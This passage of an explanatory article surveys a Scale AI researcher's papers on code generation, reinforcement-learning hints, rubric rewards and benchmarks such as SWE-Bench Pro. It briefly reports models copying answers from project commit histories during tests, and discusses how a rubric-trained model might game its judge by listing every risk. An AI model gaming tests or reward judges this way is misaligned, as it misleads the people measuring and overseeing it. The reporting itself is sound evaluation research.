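5. For each resulting combination, the model writes a solution in plain language. A further prompt asks it to suppose that this solution is wrong and criticise it, which leads to a second solution.
6. The model turns each solution into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and then into Python.

If the model made four observations every time, this would produce 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 programs. In practice there were usually 300 to 400. Many of the observations may be false, but they only have to push the model towards different ideas.

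The measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. If $c$ of $n$ programs pass, the standard estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 out of 10 programs work, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53%. The main results are for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The team used only problems from May 2024 or later, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended that April.

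| Model | One attempt | 200 plain attempts | 200 attempts with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The abstract compares Claude's 77.0% with 60.6% for repeated sampling, but the 60.6% is GPT-4o's score. Claude's own improvement over repeated sampling was larger, at 21 points.

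A score over 200 attempts overstates how useful any method is in practice, since few users can submit 200 answers. The team therefore discarded programs that failed the few sample tests published with each problem, and PlanSearch then reached 77.1% with 20 submissions. When only one attempt counted, it often did worse than plain sampling, because spreading attempts over many ideas makes any particular idea less likely. PlanSearch also uses more computation per program, but it still did better than plain sampling at equal computation if the budget was large enough.

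The researchers measured variety by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether pairs of programs used similar ideas. The share of pairs that didn't was a good predictor of how much a model gained from extra attempts. Post-training seems to reduce this variety. One DeepSeek base model did worse than its post-trained version with a single attempt but better with many. Wang and colleagues therefore thought the problem should be fixed in post-training, and cited OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length before answering. The tiny gain for o1-mini fits that view, and suggests that PlanSearch helps less with models that already search on their own.

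### Browsers, puzzles and large codebases

The Scale Labs list also includes an October 2024 study which found that refusal learned in chat did not carry over reliably to models acting in a browser. Hendryx was eighth of 12 authors and Zifan Wang was last. EnigmaEval, a benchmark of long reasoning problems that combine text and images, followed in February 2025. Hendryx was eighth of its ten authors, Yue was ninth, and Dan Hendrycks, a different researcher with a similar name, was last.

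*SWE-Bench Pro*, from September 2025, has been used and criticized far more. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, the usual programming test, and less exposed to contamination. Hendryx was 14th of 22 authors, listed next to Zifan Wang.

An agent gets the code of a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. It must change the code so that certain failing tests pass, without breaking tests that already pass. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines.

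Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 276 come from private code that Scale bought from start-ups. Scale keeps the other 858 secret as a future check for overfitting, much like GSM1k. The public projects have licences such as the GPL, which the team hoped would deter companies from training on them.

At launch, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. They solved 14.9% and 17.8%, respectively, of the tasks based on the start-ups' code. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but the start-up tasks aren't matched to the public ones and may be harder.

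Scores have risen quickly since, partly because the conditions changed. Some earlier runs had a cost limit and stopped at 50 turns, but most models on Scale's ranking now get up to 250 turns and no cost limit. By November 2025 Deng and colleagues had reported 41.8% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. In October 2026 the top entry on Scale's ranking was Muse Spark 1.1, with 61.5%. Figures from elsewhere are higher. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the best public score at 80.3%, and *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), by the software vendor Morph, lists a second-hand figure of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the software around a model affects its score. The Center for AI Safety runs every model with the same basic tools for this reason, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

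OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the public tasks. Software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task didn't mention, and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests checked so little that unfinished work could pass.

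OpenAI's models compete on this test, but an outsider reached a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names that the original programmers chose. Deng's team foresaw this problem and listed the expected names where they thought it necessary, but they evidently missed some. The LessWrong author raised the issue with the project and says nobody replied.

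A score of 80% looks too high if 30% of the tasks are broken. This is partly because thin tests make a task easier, and an overly strict test may still accept some correct solutions. Models may also have copied answers. The company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes changing the official test environment to block this. A licence that discourages training does not stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test.

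## What did his team study in 2025, and when did he leave Scale AI?

By 2025 Hendryx was leading research on reasoning and agents, a change evident from his papers' author lists but not from his job titles. Between January and July 2025, Scale Labs published four papers listing him as last author, one on testing agents and three on training models by reinforcement learning.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), the January paper, is a benchmark of 485 questions that a model can answer only by using several tools in a row, such as a web search and then a calculation. People checked every final answer and marked the steps leading to it as right or wrong. The best model, o1-preview, answered 61.8% of the questions correctly, and most models answered fewer than half correctly. The team found that reward models trained on individual steps were better at picking out good attempts than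 reward models trained only on final answers.

The next papers did without step-by-step labels and used a cheaper signal.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program can compute, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests on code. In GRPO, the algorithm behind two of the three training papers, the model answers each problem several times. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

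$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in four is right, its $\hat A_i$ is 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore wastes the hardest problems, which might be the ones the model could learn the most from.

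### Hints for problems the model can't solve

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) began by asking what reinforcement learning teaches a model. Hendryx and Vaskar Nath were the two primary authors, so Hendryx's role is clearer than in most of his papers. The team trained Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and examined the problems each model failed before training but solved afterwards. If the untrained model had solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, they counted it as self-distillation, meaning the model had become more reliable at something it could already do. If it had failed all 16, they counted it as a capability gain.

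Self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had failed, so the larger models, which had failed fewer, gained less in absolute terms. Even the share counted as capability gain is probably too high, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail 16 times in a row in 44% of cases. The paper therefore calls its measure "effective" rather than absolute capability gain.

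If training mostly reinforces what a model can already reach, then one way to teach it more is to bring more solutions within reach. The method, called Guide, works like this:

1. The model attempts a problem several times without help.
2. If any attempt succeeds, training goes on as usual.
3. If they all fail, the software adds hints to the prompt and the model makes the same number of attempts again.
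4. The algorithm compares the rewards of all the attempts, with and without hints, and updates the model.

GPT-4o wrote the hints from a human solution, with instructions to point towards the method without doing any of the calculations.

The difficulty is that the model won't have hints when people use it. Simply reinforcing the successful answers would teach it to solve problems *given* a hint. Guide therefore multiplies each token's contribution to the update by an importance weight:

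$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_t \mid q,\, h,\, o_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model in training would write token $o_t$ after seeing only the question $q$ and the answer so far. The denominator is the probability that the earlier version of the model, which wrote the answer, gave the same token when it could also see the hint $h$. If a token had a probability of 0.8 with the hint and has 0.2 without it, its weight is 0.25. The update then raises the probability of the answer without the hint, and gives less weight to tokens that the hint made likely.

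This correction reduces the influence of tokens the model would never write unaided, which are often the ones it most needs to learn. The team partly rebalanced the weights to give those tokens more influence. They also had to remove clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move the model, because it made training with hinted answers diverge after about 50 steps.

They tested Guide on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, trained on about 94,000 problems. These are averages over seven maths benchmarks, with no hints during the test:

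| Training | One attempt | Best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Imitating the human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| Guide, hints only after every attempt fails | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| Guide, hints always | 41.0% | 60.0% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that a model that always gets hints learns hardly anything it can use without them. The paper also includes a proof that selective hints are at least as good as constant ones, but the algebra is wrong. Subtracting the proof's two expressions shows that selective hints are better only if hints do harm on problems the model can sometimes solve. The experiment suggests that they do, so the conclusion may well be right even though the proof fails.

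The gain over ordinary GRPO was small, at 1.7 percentage points for one attempt. With longer answers, it was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model but only 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. More than half of the 3.4-point gain came from one exam, AIME 2024, which has 30 questions but counts as much in the average as benchmarks with hundreds.

The paper's theory also suggests that hints should help most with problems that are nearly within the model's reach, and much less with those it has no chance of solving. If hints are equally useful on every problem, the extra progress from them is, to a first approximation, proportional to $p(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a problem unaided and $k$ is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, this is largest when $p$ is about 6%, and it is zero when $p$ is zero.

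### Hints for software agents

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that fix bugs in real software. Agents fail more often than models that answer maths questions, because they have to get many steps right before they earn any reward. Scale published the two papers three days apart. Jeff Da, first author on *Agent-RLVR*, was later joint first author on SWE-Bench Pro.

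The team assembled 817 tasks in the same format as SWE-Bench Pro's. Training had three stages:

1. The agent attempted each task, and the tests showed whether its change to the code worked.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each failed attempt along with the correct solution and wrote guidance. This included a plan, an explanation of the error and the place in the code that needed changing. The agent then tried again.
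3. The team first fine-tuned the agent on some of the successful unguided attempts. They then paired successes with failures on the same task and used DPO to make the successes more likely.

The algorithm pairs each guided success with the original task description, leaving out the guidance, and uses no importance weight. Da's team ran the cycle only once, on attempts collected in advance, and expected repeated rounds of live training to work better.

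They measured the results on SWE-bench Verified, whose projects weren't in the training data:

| Version of Qwen-2.5-72B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% |
| Trained without guidance | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful attempts only | 20.8% |
| Agent-RLVR | 22.4% |
| Agent-RLVR, with a reward model choosing among 32 attempts | 27.8% |

The score more than doubled, but guidance accounts for only 2.6 of the 13 points gained. The paper gives a margin of about 3.5 points on each trained model's score, so this is weak evidence that guidance helped at all. The evidence is a little stronger when the models get 32 attempts at each task. At least one attempt succeeded on 38.4% of tasks after training with guidance, compared with 34.2% after training without it. Some of the training attempts also came from Claude, so part of the overall improvement may be a weaker model imitating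 a stronger one. Even the best score was low for the time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of tasks with a similar but more elaborate set-up.

Scale AI promoted this line of work on 23 June 2025 in a blog post, *The Future of AI Learning Environments*. The post argued that superintelligence will require environments that combine verifiable rewards with interaction. It also described the hints as a "student-teacher" framework that had significantly accelerated learning, a generous description of gains of two or three points. The company lists the post under Priya Khandelwal's name. Hendryx may have contributed, but the byline gives no reason to attribute the post's views to him.

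The principle of helping a model only where it can't succeed alone has lasted better than the particular method. *MODHARNESS-RL* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often an agent makes each kind of mistake during training, and adds guidance only for mistakes that don't become rarer. On a test of finding bugs in code, this improved scores by 12% to 20% over training with a fixed set-up. However, the agents keep the guidance after training, so the model never has to learn to work without it.

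### Rewards from a checklist

No program can check whether medical advice is good. For such questions developers had mostly relied on reward models trained on human preferences, which can end up rewarding length or neat formatting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced them with a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria against which an answer is graded. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum:

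$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

One question in the training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Three of the criteria in its rubric, with the weights used in the experiments, are:

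- Essential (1.0): recommends about 150 milliequivalents.
- Important (0.7): explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, because correcting it too fast is dangerous.
- Optional (0.3): mentions that the patient's test results indicate severe acidosis.

If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third criteria would score (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. An answer that gave the wrong dose but met the other two would score 0.5, which seems high for advice that could harm the patient. GRPO would still steer the model away from that answer as long as the other answers to the same question scored higher on average.

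The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, and another copy on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The main reported gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative gains over training with a judge that just scores each answer from 1 to 10. They come from a second version of the method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, rather than from the version that uses a weighted sum.

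A further experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, shows where the improvement came from:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

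Just showing the judge a good answer produced about two thirds of the gain. A rubric written without a good answer did no better than that, although the paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better. Machine-written rubrics worked as well as human ones, provided the machine had an expert's answer to work from, which is the useful result for a company that pays experts. The weights mattered little, and removing them raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

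The main objection to the method is that a model may learn to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers. For example, it could mention every possible risk to meet more criteria. The rubrics include "pitfall" criteria for common errors, but leaving these out made no difference to the score. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench tests, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses could have benefited in both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because the questions have fixed answers, but that gain was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues criticised preference-based rewards as open to this kind of exploitation, but didn't list it among the limitations of their own method.

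The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026, according to the reference list of *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a later paper on training with rubrics. By then many researchers were working on rubrics. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concluded that rubrics are useful even where a program can check the final answer, because they can penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. It also cited work in which combining rubric and verifiable rewards did better than using either alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) incorporated feedback from subject experts into rubrics for training agents.

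Anisha Gunjal, who had published on hallucinations in image models while at Scale in 2023, also continued to work on rubrics. In January 2026, Gunjal and Mohit Raghavendra, the first author of the superficial alignment paper, published a study, without Hendryx as a co-author, of rubrics for checking the work of software agents.

### Benchmarks without an answer key

His last two papers on the Scale Labs list are about evaluation. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) argues that benchmarks made of problems people have already solved reward the wrong thing, and that a benchmark should instead set a goal scientists want to reach, so that a better score is itself an advance. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to just under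 three. The team had OpenAI's o3 propose changes to the leading program, ran about 900 versions and kept building on the best. To prevent cheating, their software kept the data and the measure of error constant. The best version cut the time from 175.2 seconds to 172.7, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower precision. This 1.4% saving was about as large as the previous improvement by human contestants, but it came from a fairly ordinary engineering technique. The paper itself says that the models' more original ideas were not groundbreaking.

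The other paper, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applied rubrics to "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. People spent over 2,800 hours writing its 101 research requests and 2,593 grading criteria, without help from language models. The best agents, from Google and OpenAI, met fewer than 68% of the criteria on average. They often missed things that a well-informed reader would expect but the request didn't spell out. Hendryx was 14th of 16 authors.

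### Leaving Scale AI

*ResearchRubrics* is also the best evidence that Hendryx had left Scale AI by 10 November 2025, when the company published it. The paper lists him with a note that he did the work while at Scale AI. Clinton Wang, who co-wrote *Agent-RLVR* with him, has the same note, but the paper lists most of the other authors as current staff.

Other records suggest that he stayed longer. On 27 December 2025, Hendryx's page still described him as leading Scale's generative AI machine learning team, and The Org still listed him at the company in April 2026. The note on the paper is better evidence, because somebody had to add it deliberately, and people often forget to update such pages. A December 2025 copy of *Progress over Points* also gives Scale as his affiliation, but that may date from September, when Scale first published the paper. Its main experiment started from the fastest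 program as of August 2025, so he probably left between August and early November.

Meta completed its investment in Scale in June 2025, according to Contrary Research. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. Hendryx seems to have given no public reason for leaving, and only the timing connects his departure with either event. He isn't named on any of the papers Scale Labs published between mid-November 2025 and February 2026, and he doesn't appear to have announced a new job.
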